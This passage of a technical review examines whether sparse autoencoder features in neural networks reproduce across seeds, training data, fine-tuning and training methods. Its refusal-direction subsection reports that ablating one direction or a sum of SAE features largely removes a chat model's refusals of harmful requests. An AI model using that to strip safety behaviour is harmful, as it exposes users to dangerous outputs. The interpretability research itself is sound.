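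The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. Choi and colleagues trained two SAE types, TopK and MP-SAE, on the image model CLIP, with three seeds each and about 128 active features per input. MP-SAE picks its active features one at a time, each to fit what the earlier ones left unexplained. The researchers matched features by decoder direction and compared the matched pairs in three ways.

| Agreement between seeds | TopK | MP-SAE |
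|---|---|---|
| Decoder vectors (cosine) | 0.558 | 0.694 |
| Activity profiles over 50,000 images (cosine) | 0.696 | 0.653 |
| Feature strengths (correlation) | 0.499 | 0.276 |

MP-SAE had the more reproducible directions but the less reproducible activity. It picks features one at a time, which probably amplifies small differences because each choice changes what is left for later ones. The ranking stayed the same when Choi and colleagues matched features by activity instead, so the matching rule did not cause the reversal.

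The rows of the table are not directly comparable, because each measure has its own chance level. Activity profiles contain no negative numbers, so their cosine cannot fall below zero, and unrelated features can have a high cosine. Suppose two features fire independently and always at the same strength. The cosine of their profiles is about 0.1 if each fires on 10% of images and about 0.5 if each fires on half of them, though their correlation is zero in both cases. A cosine of 0.7 could therefore be strong evidence of a match between rare features but weak evidence of one between common features.

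### Networks that have learned nothing

If the features of two SAEs match more closely than random directions would, the SAEs have found some common structure in the activations, but the network may not have learned that structure. Even a network with random weights transforms its inputs systematically. Researchers can test for this by training SAEs in the same way on a randomly initialized network.

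Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models of many sizes after randomizing the models' weights in several ways. In many settings, these SAEs scored about as well on reconstruction and automatic explanations as SAEs trained on the real models. This is probably because a random network still passes on information about its input. A feature that fires on one particular word is easy to explain, whether or not the network has learned anything about that word.

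In a control by Gerasimov and colleagues, reproducibility distinguished a trained GPT-2 from a randomly initialized one. They trained SAEs on the random network with the same settings as before and estimated each feature's probability of reappearing. The share of stable features collapsed over a wide range of similarity thresholds, while the SAEs for the trained GPT-2 kept a large stable group. Many features of the random network still had high detection scores, so explanations alone would not have been enough to reveal the problem.

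This is the best evidence so far that stable features reflect something the network learned. But it comes from one architecture and one SAE type. It also concerns whole dictionaries, so it does not show that any particular stable feature in the trained network was learned.

As another comparison, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on real activations but froze either the encoder or the decoder at its random starting weights. In a third version, each decoder vector could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. These baselines came close to fully trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), on finding single features that detect a given concept (0.69 against 0.72), and on changing the model's behaviour in a targeted way (0.73 against 0.72).

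Two SAEs with frozen random decoders match in direction only at chance level, so SAEs can score well on these benchmarks without any reproducible directions. Ghosh and colleagues saw something similar in SAEs trained on little data. One of their tests switches off the features linked to one category and checks whether other categories are unaffected. On this test, SAEs trained on 5 million activations scored about as well as the reference SAE trained on 500 million, although very few of their features closely matched it.

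### The dead salmon

Picking the best of 16,384 cosines without a null fails to account for how high the best one would be by chance. The same kind of mistake produced a false result in 2009, when brain researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where the signal was significantly related to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

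*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem. It defines a dead salmon as a case in which a full analysis finds an explanation in a system known to lack the relevant mechanism. In a simple example, it runs 300 film reviews through a language model with random weights and correlates the activations with whether each review is positive. Several correlations have a p-value below 0.05, but a correction for multiple tests should remove them. The harder cases are effects far larger than chance but no larger than in a random network, such as the plausible explanations Heap and colleagues found.

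The paper proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. A researcher who says that a feature represents a concept is estimating part of a simplified model of the network from a limited set of activations. The claim should come with a measure of uncertainty, a comparison with a suitable null, and an argument that the data could distinguish this explanation from its rivals. Repeated runs measure part of the uncertainty, but when many dictionaries fit equally well, the researcher has to add assumptions or ask a different question.

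The suitable null depends on the claim. Randomizing all the weights tests whether training mattered at all. The paper also suggests randomizing a single block, rotating the activations at random, or using a checkpoint from early in training. The early checkpoint could show whether a feature appeared before the ability it supposedly explains.

The analogy with the salmon is limited because the fish did not respond to the photographs, whereas a random network does respond to its input. An explanation such as "fires on the word *lock*" can accurately describe a feature in a random network, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the network had learned a concept.

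### Do matching directions have matching effects?

For steering, researchers need to know whether corresponding features change the model's output in the same way. They can remove each feature in turn and compare the results (ablation), or swap one feature for its counterpart (substitution). Gerasimov and colleagues cite a benchmark, under review in 2026, that uses both tests to judge methods for matching features across seeds.

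*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* tested the link between direction and effect in a toy model whose true features are known. The model compresses 32 input features into 8 dimensions and represents 22 of them well. The study trained a good TopK SAE (k = 4) and a deliberately poor one (k = 13), and matched each of the 22 true features to the nearest decoder vector, ignoring sign. It then presented each true feature alone 500 times and checked whether the matched SAE feature ever fired. The study calls a matched feature that never fired causally inert, because removing it could not have any effect.

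Among matches with a cosine of at least 0.90, 2 of 22 were inert in the good SAE and 3 of 18 in the poor one. The paper's abstract gives a much higher figure for the poor SAE, 77%, which is 17 of all 22 matches in an earlier run. Only about a tenth of the matches in that run reached 0.90, so the 77% is weak evidence about close matches.

The inert matches in the good SAE had cosines of 0.9997 and 0.9998. In both cases, the toy model stored two true features as opposite directions along one line, and the SAE learned a single feature for the line. This feature fired for one of the two true features and never for the other, but the absolute cosine counted it as a match for both. The signed cosine for each inert match would have been about −1, which would have ruled it out as a match. PW-MCC could hide the same error when comparing two SAEs.

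The study also included a small test on a published SAE for GPT-2, using 83 concepts defined by example sentences. Only 7 concepts had a feature with a cosine of at least 0.5, and one of those 7 features never fired when its concept was present. With so few cases, the true rate of such failures could be anywhere from under 1% to almost 60%.

Conversely, features with different directions can have the same effect. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) sampled 128 features from each of several SAEs for an image-processing network and paired each feature with its match in every SAE trained from another seed. Removing a feature often changed the network's output in much the same way as removing its match, but the cosine between their decoder vectors did not predict which pairs would do this. A rule that required high cosines between both the decoder vectors and the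 encoder vectors still made more wrong predictions than the study's preferred rule, which was wrong for at most 1.3% of the pairs in any setting.

The physics networks show how different directions can have equal effects. *PhysSAE* removes feature k by subtracting its contribution from the last hidden layer. The output is a weighted sum of that layer, so at position x and time t it changes by

Δu(x, t) = zₖ(x, t) · (W dₖ)

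Here zₖ is the feature's strength, dₖ its decoder vector and W the output weights. In the networks with a single output, W dₖ is one number. Two decoder vectors at right angles can give the same number. If their features also fire at the same places and times with the same strength, removing either feature has the same effect.

*PhysSAE* measures how concentrated an effect is by the smallest share of all positions and times that contains 80% of it. The paper reports that this share is stable across seeds of the physics network, with a standard deviation below 0.05 for four of six equations. However, the table it cites lists standard deviations from 0.11 to 0.33, perhaps because they include differences between physical concepts. The study did not compare the share across SAE seeds, and two effects can each cover 30% of the domain without overlapping. *PhysSAE* therefore does not establish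 that SAEs with different features reproduce the same effects.

Features can also repeat across seeds without detectably contributing to the behaviour they are supposed to explain. *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal* compared the language model Qwen3-4B with a version fine-tuned on mathematics, using crosscoders, which are SAEs that learn one dictionary for the paired activations of two models. Features specific to one model recurred across seeds. But in 100 paired tests, the effect of removing them was not detectably more specific to the mathematical task than the effect of a random change of the same size.

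The study then replaced the fine-tuned model with a second copy of the original. When both sides received identical activations, none of the 12 crosscoders found any features specific to one side. When the two sides received different halves of the data, the crosscoders found 50 to 200 times as many such features as in the real comparison, with about the same stability across seeds. Since the models were the same, these features reflected the difference in data. A comparison with a random network would not have revealed this source of error.

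## Dictionaries trained on other data or on a changed model

Repeating a training run with new seeds shows only how much a dictionary depends on its random start, because the text and language model stay the same. Changing the text can affect the learned features much more. In a series of 73 small SAEs trained on GPT-2, an SAE trained with a new seed contained about 55% of the first SAE's features, while one trained on a different text collection contained only 6–29%.

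### Data, seeds and settings compared

The table shows how many features had a close match in the other dictionary, judged by decoder vectors. Both dictionaries had 12,288 features.

| What differed between the two SAEs | Features matched |
|---|---|
| Seed | 55–56% |
| SAE type (TopK, BatchTopK or JumpReLU) | 43–60% |
| Sparsity (k = 16, 32 or 64) | 33–56% |
| Text: the Pile and RedPajama | 29% |
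| Text: OpenWebText and RedPajama | 24% |
| Text: OpenWebText and TinyStories | 15% |
| Text: the Pile and TinyStories | 11% |
| Text: RedPajama and TinyStories | 6% |

The three lowest figures all involve TinyStories, which is unsurprising because it consists of simple stories for children. But even between the Pile and RedPajama, both broad collections, the overlap was only about half that between two seeds. Dictionary size mattered less. In a dictionary of 3,072 features, 78–89% had a match in one of 12,288.

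The SAEs for the Pile and RedPajama all used the same seed, so those compared across datasets probably started from the same weights. That would raise the overlap, so the true effect of the data may be even larger. The series covers mainly one layer of one small model, and the SAEs were still changing with further training, as only about 70% of the features matched between 100 million and 400 million tokens. The matching also let several features share a partner, which makes all the percentages slightly too high.

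More training would not remove the effect of the data. Ghosh and colleagues' theorem on when two dictionaries converge assumes that both runs minimise the same average loss over the same population of activations. Training on different text changes that average, so even a perfect optimiser with unlimited data could return different features.

### The refusal direction

An SAE's training data can determine whether it has a feature for a behaviour that matters for safety, such as refusing harmful requests. Earlier work had found that removing a single direction from a chat model's activations largely stops it from refusing them. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) tested how well SAEs represent this refusal direction, computed as the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and on harmless instructions.

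Two ReLU SAEs were trained on the small model Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat with identical settings and 400 million tokens each, one using the Pile and the other using LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. More than 32 features from the Pile SAE were needed to approximate the refusal direction better than a single feature from the chat SAE. Removing that feature's direction from the model also suppressed refusals slightly better than removing the refusal direction itself. The closest Pile feature did worse, and seemed to respond to harmful subjects in general, including words such as "bomb".

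Kissane and colleagues suggest that harmful instructions are too rare in the Pile for an SAE to learn a dedicated feature for them. They also trained SAEs on the base model, the version before chat training. A base-model SAE trained on conversations represented the refusal direction better than a chat-model SAE trained on the Pile, so the text mattered more than the model. But they trained only one SAE for each combination of model and dataset, and they acknowledge that a more rigorous study would vary the seed.

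Later work shows that an SAE trained on general text can capture refusal, but only with many features. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) used an SAE with 65,536 features, trained on the base version of Gemma-2-2B with 2 billion tokens of general text. In the chat version, the feature that responded most selectively to harmful instructions had a cosine of 0.10 with the refusal direction, while a weighted sum of 64 features reached 0.51. Removing that sum cut the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, much as removing the refusal direction itself did. An auditor looking for a single refusal feature in this SAE could easily miss the mechanism.

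Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that fine-tuning SAEs on chat data made them better at detecting harmful requests, but closed only about half the gap between them and simple classifiers trained directly on the activations.

### Training on one field or on the model's own text

If a general dictionary has no room for rare concepts, researchers can train one on a single field instead. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained JumpReLU SAEs for two Gemma-2 models on 195,000 medical questions and answers. These SAEs explained 15–20% more variance than the general Gemma Scope SAEs of comparable size. They had features for infectious mononucleosis and for fractures of the femur, while many of the Gemma Scope features active on the same kind of text responded to common words such as "often" and "get".

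Part of the gain in explained variance probably comes from the match between training and test text. In the experiment by Kissane and colleagues, each SAE explained about 6 percentage points more variance than the other on the kind of text it was trained on. The medical SAEs, with dictionaries of up to a million features, also saw only 49 million tokens, which was too few for most features to stabilize in the experiments by Ghosh and colleagues. A narrow field may need less data, but testing whether these features repeat would require training a second medical SAE with a new seed.

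Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, trained SAEs on text written by the language model itself. They suspected that SAEs become unstable when the training text contains material the model never learned to handle. To avoid such material, they gave the model only the start-of-text marker and let it write freely. They then trained two TopK SAEs with different seeds on each text collection and counted the one-to-one decoder matches with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

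| Language model | Own text | Instruction data | The Pile | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 71.5% | 61.1–71.4% | – | – |
| Pythia 2.8B | 29.1% | 12.8–22.3% | – | – |
| GPT-2 | 52.6% | – | 54.1% | 52.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 55.2% | – | 57.8% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 38.8% | – | 38.9% | 42.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.4% | – | 22.2% | 22.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.1% | – | 10.7% | 9.4% |

The instruction data consisted of three collections of tasks and answers, and the Pythia models had not been trained to follow instructions. Pythia 2.8B was the only model whose own text gave clearly more repeatable features than all three collections. Text written by the smaller Pythia model gave fewer repeatable features on the larger model than the larger model's own text did (22.9% versus 29.1%).

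The method did not increase overlap compared with training on general text. The Pile gave more overlap than the model's own text on all five models, and FineWeb, a collection of web pages, gave more on four. Cho and colleagues suggest that the generated text lacked variety. For example, the first tokens of Gemma's texts covered only 0.4% of its vocabulary. However, classifiers built on SAEs trained on the generated text were the most accurate in 12 of 18 comparisons.

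The differences between language models are much larger than those between texts, perhaps because of the training settings. Every SAE was trained on only 100 to 150 million tokens, and the learning rate for Llama 3.1 8B was less than a third of that for GPT-2. The SAEs for the larger models may therefore have moved less from their random initializations. Each percentage comes from a single pair of runs, so a difference of a point or two is weak evidence.

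### Separating the seed from the data

Suppose an SAE trained on medical text and one trained on news share only 20% of their features. The dictionaries may be unreliable, in which case two SAEs trained on the same medical text with different seeds would also disagree. Or the dictionaries may be reliable and differ because the news lacks many medical concepts. Distinguishing these cases requires more than one SAE per collection.

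A better design trains several SAEs on each collection, with the same settings and number of tokens but a different seed for every SAE. With two collections, A and B, the effect of the data is

data effect = (overlap within A + overlap within B)/2 − overlap between A and B

For OpenWebText and TinyStories in the GPT-2 series, this gives (54.9 + 55.7)/2 − 15.5 ≈ 40 percentage points. The other 45 points of disagreement already occur between dictionaries trained on the same text with different seeds.

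The next step is to run all the SAEs on one held-out test set, with equal parts from A and B. Each feature of an SAE trained on A then falls into one of these groups:

| Recurs in other runs on A | Recurs in runs on B | Fires on test text from B | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely | – | – | The feature depends on the seed |
| Usually | Usually | – | The feature is robust to this change of data |
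| Usually | Rarely | Rarely | B has few examples of the concept |
| Usually | Rarely | Often | The runs on B represent the concept differently or leave it out |

In the last case, a researcher can check whether a few features from B together reproduce the missing one, as Kissane and colleagues did for the refusal direction. If they do, the B dictionary still represents the concept but splits it across several features.

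The number of seeds limits how strong the evidence can be. If the data made no difference, any other division of the SAEs into two equal groups would be as likely to produce a large data effect. Two SAEs per collection, as in the experiment by Cho and colleagues, can be divided in only three ways, so the p-value cannot fall below 1/3. With four per collection, there are 35 divisions and the lowest possible p-value is 0.03. With five, there are 126 and it is 0.008. Training each SAE on a separate sample of its collection would also test whether features recur in new text of the same kind, as the brain studies tested components across people and sessions.

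### Retraining on an unchanged model

A similar problem arises in studies of fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a finished language model to a task. Researchers often train an SAE at each checkpoint (a saved state of the model), starting from the weights of the previous SAE. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) justifies this warm start on the grounds that activations change gradually during training. A feature usually keeps its number from one SAE to the next, so researchers can measure how far it has moved. However, the SAE's additional training can also move its features, even if the language model stays the same.

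*Null-step control for SAE feature drift*, the data release for an anonymous 2026 paper, separately measures the drift caused by retraining. A null step retrains the original model's SAE by the same recipe, again on the original model's activations, so any drift must come from the retraining. The paper applies this control to a small language model fine-tuned on school mathematics problems, using SAEs with 7,168 features.

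For one JumpReLU SAE, at layer 18, retraining alone accounted for 95.1% of the drift during fine-tuning. Features that had stopped firing stay frozen, which lowers the average drift, and correcting for them reduced the share to 91.3%. To illustrate the correction with invented figures, let drift be one minus the average cosine between a feature's old and new decoder vectors, and suppose it is 0.20 with fine-tuning and 0.19 without. The raw share is 0.19/0.20 = 95%. If 10% of the features are frozen with fine-tuning and 6% without, the drift per live feature is 0.20/0.90 ≈ 0.222 and 0.19/0.94 ≈ 0.202, and the share falls to 91%.

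In this example, subtracting the null drift leaves 0.01 attributable to fine-tuning. Subtraction assumes that the two drifts are additive, which is roughly true when one of them is small. If retraining lowers a feature's cosine to 0.81 and fine-tuning independently lowers it to 0.99, together they lower it to about 0.81 × 0.99 ≈ 0.80.

The result is a strong reason not to interpret raw drift as a change in the model, but the percentages apply to one setting. The paper repeated the SAE training with several seeds but did not repeat the fine-tuning. It omits layer 23 because no SAE reconstructed that layer's activations acceptably.

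The same control would suit a method that Anthropic described in 2024 in its online research journal, the Transformer Circuits Thread. The method fine-tunes a dictionary on the new data and on the new model in separate stages, to distinguish their effects. Each stage also involves retraining, so fine-tuning with the data and model unchanged would show how much drift to expect from retraining alone.

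### Keeping the dictionary fixed

Another way to avoid retraining drift is to use the same SAE throughout. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) applies one published SAE to Gemma 3 1B before, during and after fine-tuning on four tasks. Because the SAE never changes, any difference in its output must come from the model's activations. However, a fixed SAE cannot gain features for anything new the model learns.

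This approach works only if the old dictionary still fits the new model, and early results were mixed. In 2024, *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* found that SAEs performed much worse on a fine-tuned Gemma-2b, but not on a fine-tuned Mistral-7B. That year, Kissane and colleagues reported in *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* that adapting a Mistral-7B SAE with 5 million chat activations made it competitive with one trained from scratch on 800 million tokens.

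Galichin and colleagues later used six language models to separate the effect of the text from the effect of the model. Applying a base-model SAE to conversations instead of general text raised the unexplained variance by about 5%. Switching to the chat model's activations added only another 2–3%.

A dictionary can keep fitting even when fine-tuning changes how the model uses its features. Galichin and colleagues ran identical text through the base and chat models and selected the tokens whose activations in the two models had a cosine similarity below 0.9. On these tokens, the two sets of active features overlapped by only 0.1 to 0.5 out of 1. They conclude that fine-tuning mainly changes when existing features fire. Small drift in the decoder vectors therefore doesn't show that fine-tuning had little effect. But the overlap needs its own null baseline, since any activation change of that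 size would switch some features on and others off.

### Models trained independently

A direction is likely to keep its meaning after fine-tuning because the fine-tuned model starts from the base model's weights. Models trained from separate random initializations lack this shared starting point. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) tested SAE transfer between nine Pythia-70M models that differ only in their seed.

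An SAE trained on one model mostly failed on the others, with explained variance ranging from −2.11 to 0.75 depending on the layer. A negative value means that always guessing the average activation would have done better. The dictionaries still looked alike by the usual measure. In the middle layers, at least 99% of the features had a counterpart with a cosine above 0.5, and the average best cosine was 0.91–0.93.

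McCann then looked for the rotation that best aligns two models. If the rows of A₁ and A₂ hold the two models' activations on the same text, the task is to find the orthogonal matrix R that minimises

‖A₂R − A₁‖

The singular value decomposition A₂ᵀA₁ = UΣVᵀ gives the solution directly as R = UVᵀ. After this rotation, the same SAE explained 0.85–0.99 of the variance. The rotations were far from the identity matrix, and McCann could not distinguish them statistically from random ones.

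The high decoder similarity of 0.91–0.93 is hard to reconcile with such rotations. If the second model's activations are a randomly rotated copy of the first's, its features should be rotated too, and the best match for a feature among 4,096 random directions in 512 dimensions has a cosine of only about 0.16. The similarity more likely comes from the SAE training, which used only 256 passages of 256 tokens. If the SAEs also shared their starting weights, training on so little data may have left them close to those weights.

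Good reconstruction after the rotation is also weaker evidence than it seems. In a smaller model that McCann tested in the same way, explained variance was 0.94–0.98 even on random Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations. An SAE can therefore score well on data that matches the activations only in mean and covariance, and a rotation can produce that match.

The activity of individual features is a better test. On the Pythia models, the rotation raised the correlation between a feature's activity on one model and on another from at most 0.08 to between 0.25 and 0.44. The models thus seem to share some structure that the SAE detects, but many features still respond differently.

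McCann's companion post, *Features of SAEs are universal*, recommends reporting decoder similarity together with explained variance before and after the rotation. Because noise can also achieve good explained variance after the rotation, researchers should also report the correlation in activity, measured on text not used to fit the rotation.

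## Training methods that make dictionaries repeat

If runs disagree because nothing in the loss favours one dictionary over another, researchers can add something that does. The most direct option is to reward agreement itself. Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*, trained several SAEs side by side on the same data and added this penalty to their loss:

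penalty = α × average over all pairs of SAEs of (1 − S)

Here S is the average, over one SAE's features, of each feature's highest cosine similarity to any feature of the other SAE. The method, called Mutual Feature Regularization, also restarts an SAE with new random weights if too many of its features stay inactive early in training. It improved reconstruction loss by up to 21% on GPT-2, though these SAEs had only 3,072 features and were trained on only 2 million tokens.

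Once a penalty pushes SAEs to agree, their agreement is no longer evidence that the features are right. Marks and colleagues tested SAEs trained without the penalty on data with 512 known features. Features with a close match in a second SAE also tended to be closer to a true feature (correlation 0.625), but 5 to 15 features per SAE, depending on the run, matched well across SAEs and resembled no true feature.

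A method that raises agreement between runs may help training find the structure of the data, or it may only reduce the effect of the random initialization. In an extreme case, if every run used the same frozen random decoder, the dictionaries would agree perfectly without having learned anything.

Several checks help separate the two explanations. On synthetic data, researchers can test whether the dictionary recovers the known features. On real activations, they can measure reconstruction on held-out data, test how the features affect the model's behaviour, and train each run on different text to see whether the dictionaries still agree. No single check is enough, since the frozen random decoder would agree across runs whatever the text, and SAEs with frozen random parts came close to trained ones in the behaviour tests of Korznikov and colleagues.

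### Pooling features from several runs

Gerasimov and colleagues build one dictionary from many:

1. Train several SAEs that differ only in their starting weights.
2. Go through all their features in order, adding a feature to the pool only if its cosine similarity to every feature already there is below 0.7.
3. For each pooled feature, estimate the reappearance probability from the source SAEs.
4. Start a new SAE from the 16,384 pooled features with the highest probabilities.
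5. Train it on about 2 million more tokens.

Like Icasso, this procedure groups near-duplicates from many runs and ranks the results. But Icasso represents each cluster by its most central member, while pooling keeps whichever feature comes first, so its outcome can depend on the order. For example, three features could lie in a plane at 0, 40 and 80 degrees, so that neighbours have a cosine of 0.77 and the outer two have a cosine of 0.17. If the feature at 0 degrees comes first, pooling drops the one at 40 and keeps the one at 80. If the one at 40 comes first, pooling drops both of the others.

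Unlike Icasso, pooling ranks features by how many runs contain them, so a feature from a single run can't rank high, though it could under Icasso's formula. Pooling also trains the selected features further so that features from different runs can adjust to one another, whereas Icasso reports its centres unchanged.

After tuning, the pooled SAE explained nearly as much variance as the original SAEs. An SAE built from the least reproducible features did worse than one started from random weights and trained for the same 2 million tokens. On standard benchmarks, the pooled SAE was slightly better than an ordinary one at detecting a concept with a single feature (0.673 against 0.656) and at automatic explanations (0.850 against 0.818). It was slightly worse on two tests that remove features to change a classifier's output (0.258 against 0.269, and 0.090 against 0.107).

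The main cost is training the source SAEs, each on a billion tokens, though a modest number of them is enough to exclude most unstable features. The researchers also tried changing the loss of a single run. If r is the reconstruction error and Σ the covariance matrix of the activations, they minimised

rᵀ(Σ + λI)^(−α) r

With α = 0, this is the usual squared error. Larger values give more weight to errors in directions where the activations vary little, where they suspected many unstable features lie. Instability fell, but explained variance fell substantially too.

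There is good reason to think pooling finds real structure, because the source runs had different starting points and nothing pushed them to produce the same features. However, the high stability before tuning is partly due to how the features were selected, and tuning made some features less likely to reappear. A stricter test would build two pools from separate sets of runs, tune them on different text, and match the resulting features between pools.

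### Ensembles

Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, keep every feature from every run. In their simpler method, naive bagging, J SAEs with different starting weights each reconstruct the activation, and the ensemble averages the results:

x̂ = (g₁(x) + g₂(x) + … + g_J(x)) / J

In boosting, each SAE learns to reconstruct the error that the earlier ones left, and the ensemble adds up the results:

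x̂ = g₁(x) + g₂(r₂) + … + g_J(r_J), with r₂ = x − g₁(x), r₃ = r₂ − g₂(r₂), and so on.

Each SAE's output is a sum of its features, so both methods are equivalent to concatenating the dictionaries. The table compares ensembles of eight SAEs with one large SAE that has the same total number of features. To measure agreement, Gadgil and colleagues ran each whole procedure five times. They found each feature's highest cosine similarity to any feature in the other four runs, then averaged these values.

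| | One large SAE | Naive bagging | Boosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GELU-1L: explained variance** | 0.946 | 0.895 | 0.961 |
| **GELU-1L: agreement** | 0.372 | 0.745 | 0.707 |
| **Pythia-160M: explained variance** | 0.987 | 0.929 | 0.998 |
| **Pythia-160M: agreement** | 0.204 | 0.731 | 0.680 |
| **Gemma-2-2B: explained variance** | 0.948 | 0.974 | 0.995 |
| **Gemma-2-2B: agreement** | 0.268 | 0.633 | 0.583 |

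Naive bagging does not change how any SAE trains, so it can't make individual features more reproducible. It only increases the number of dictionaries in which each feature could have a match. That number is four when single SAEs are compared, and 32 when each feature is compared with four other ensembles of eight SAEs. If a feature has a 5% chance of recurring in any one dictionary, its chance of at least one match rises from 19% to 81%.

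The large SAE has just as many candidates for a match, but it has another disadvantage in this comparison because Gadgil and colleagues trained it to have about as many active features per input as the whole ensemble. Sparsity therefore constrains the solution much less, and the agreement of 0.204 on Pythia is not far above what random directions would score.

The near-duplicates in a bagged ensemble can also make it harder to remove a concept. In one test, Gadgil and colleagues removed the 20 features most related to gender from a classifier meant to distinguish professors from nurses. On a scale where 1 means as accurate as a classifier trained on balanced data, boosting scored 0.066, the large SAE 0.047 and naive bagging 0.021. They suggest that bagging did worst because more than 20 similar features carried the gender information. Pooling would have merged most of these duplicates. Boosting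 produces fewer of them, but its SAEs have to be trained one after another.

### Tying features to the data

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, write the dictionary of an archetypal SAE, with one feature per row, as

D = WC + Λ

C contains 32,000 cluster centres computed from the training activations. The numbers in each row of W are non-negative and add up to 1, so each feature in WC is a weighted average of the centres. Λ allows a small, bounded correction. Training adjusts W, Λ and the encoder, but C stays fixed.

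Fel and colleagues tested the method on image models, using TopK in both versions.

| | TopK | Relaxed archetypal |
|---|---|---|
| **Variance explained (DINOv2)** | 89.5% | 89.3% |
| **Agreement between seeds (DINOv2)** | 0.542 | 0.927 |
| **Match to class directions (ViT, 32,000 features)** | 0.294 | 0.501 |
| **Detection of known objects (DINOv2)** | 0.814 | 0.945 |

The rise in agreement is hard to interpret. In the published pseudocode, W starts as the identity matrix, so feature 1 starts at centre 1, feature 2 at centre 2, and so on. Runs that share a list of centres therefore begin with the same dictionary. Without a shared start, archetypal SAEs agreed less than TopK SAEs in Brzozowski and Chung's experiment. The constraint alone therefore seems to leave plenty of room for runs to learn different dictionaries, since there are many ways to average 32,000 centres.

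The last two rows are better evidence that the method finds structure, because they compare each dictionary with something known. The third row compares the direction that an image classifier uses for each class with the most similar feature in the dictionary. The cluster centres may account for some of the gain, since the centre of a cluster of similar images probably lies close to a class direction before any training. The advantage also depends on the settings. With only 512 features and the loosest limit on Λ, the archetypal SAE scored 0.117 on the ConvNeXt model, compared with 0.168 for TopK.

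In the object test, each image was a collage of four objects from a set of 9 to 20, and the score measured how accurately the best single feature indicated whether an object was present. If all objects are equally common, a feature that never fires would be right for 56% of images with a set of 9 and 80% with a set of 20. The TopK score of 0.814 is therefore not impressive, and the improvement to 0.945 is large.

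It is unclear whether these results carry over to language models. Gerasimov and colleagues tried archetypal SAEs on text activations and could not get competitive reconstruction.

### Putting features in order

Ordered SAEs, which Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, introduced, have to reconstruct each activation from only the first ℓ features of the dictionary, for every possible ℓ:

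loss = Σ p(ℓ) · ‖x − (z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_ℓ d_ℓ)‖²

The sum runs over every cut-off ℓ, each weighted by p(ℓ). Because the early features take part in nearly every reconstruction, training makes them the most useful. Matryoshka SAEs apply the same idea to a few nested groups.

Wang and colleagues state a theorem that the best solution recovers the true features in order of frequency, assuming exactly sparse data and the spark condition. But recovering a feature lowers the loss by the error it removes, which also depends on the feature's strength. If features are at right angles, one that fires on 10% of inputs at strength 1 removes an average squared error of 0.1, while one that fires on 5% at strength 3 removes 0.45 and should be recovered first. The stated order is therefore safe to expect only if all features have similar strengths.

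Optimal matching ignores the order of features, so fixing that order can't by itself raise a similarity score. Any gain has to come from the pressure on early features. In a toy test with 100 true features in 80 dimensions, the ordered SAE matched the true dictionary with an average similarity of 0.814, compared with 0.479 for an ordinary TopK SAE. It also reconstructed the data better. Agreement between seeds rose less, from 0.572 to 0.664. In a second test with 32 true features, ordering did not clearly improve recovery when the features were almost equally common. Both types scored about 0.9, and the ordered SAE had the higher reconstruction error.

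In dictionaries of 4,096 features on Gemma-2-2B, the early features of ordered SAEs agreed more between seeds than those of Matryoshka SAEs, but the full dictionaries agreed less. The advantage over Matryoshka SAEs with random group sizes disappeared somewhere between the first 1,024 and 2,048 features. Ordered SAEs also had slightly worse reconstruction, so Wang and colleagues compared checkpoints with similar losses. They require more computation because they cover so many cut-offs.

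They also trained SAEs for Pythia-70M on two broad text collections, the Pile and Dolma. With different seeds, agreement across the collections was 0.1 to 0.2 lower than within one. With the same seed, it reached 0.8, and the order was almost identical. This same-seed agreement does not show that the dictionary is robust, because much of it was already there before training. Wang and colleagues found that the late features hardly moved from their starting positions.

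HierarchicalTopK, another nested design, did better on GPT-2. It trains one dictionary to work at several values of k. In experiments by Gerasimov and colleagues, 72% of its features were stable, compared with 52% for TopK, while explained variance fell from 0.892 to 0.876.

### Penalising large weights

*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* adds the squared size of the weights to the loss of a TopK SAE:

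loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(‖E‖² + ‖D‖²)

The decoder vectors have a fixed length of one, so the term for D is constant and the penalty acts only on the encoder. On Pythia-70M, the penalty raised the share of live features common to three seeds, under the strict rule of Paulo and Belrose, from under 2% to about 35% at every k from 40 to 320.

At k = 40, however, the penalty also reduced the number of live features from 16,384 to 1,699. The shared fraction rose from 2% to 35%, but the number of shared features rose only from about 330 to about 590. According to the study, an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 features would probably do much the same, but this was not tested. The initial 2% is also surprisingly low, since Lim and colleagues found 64% of features stable on a model of the same size, though with a looser rule.

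To test steering, the study then sampled 300 live features from each SAE, generated explanations for them, and added each explained feature's decoder vector to the model's activations on three prompts. GPT-5.1 judged whether steering had changed how the text related to the feature's concept.

| | No penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| **Features with a valid explanation** | 300 of 300 | 185 of 300 |
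| **Successful steering attempts** | 57 of 900 (6.3%) | 72 of 555 (13.0%) |

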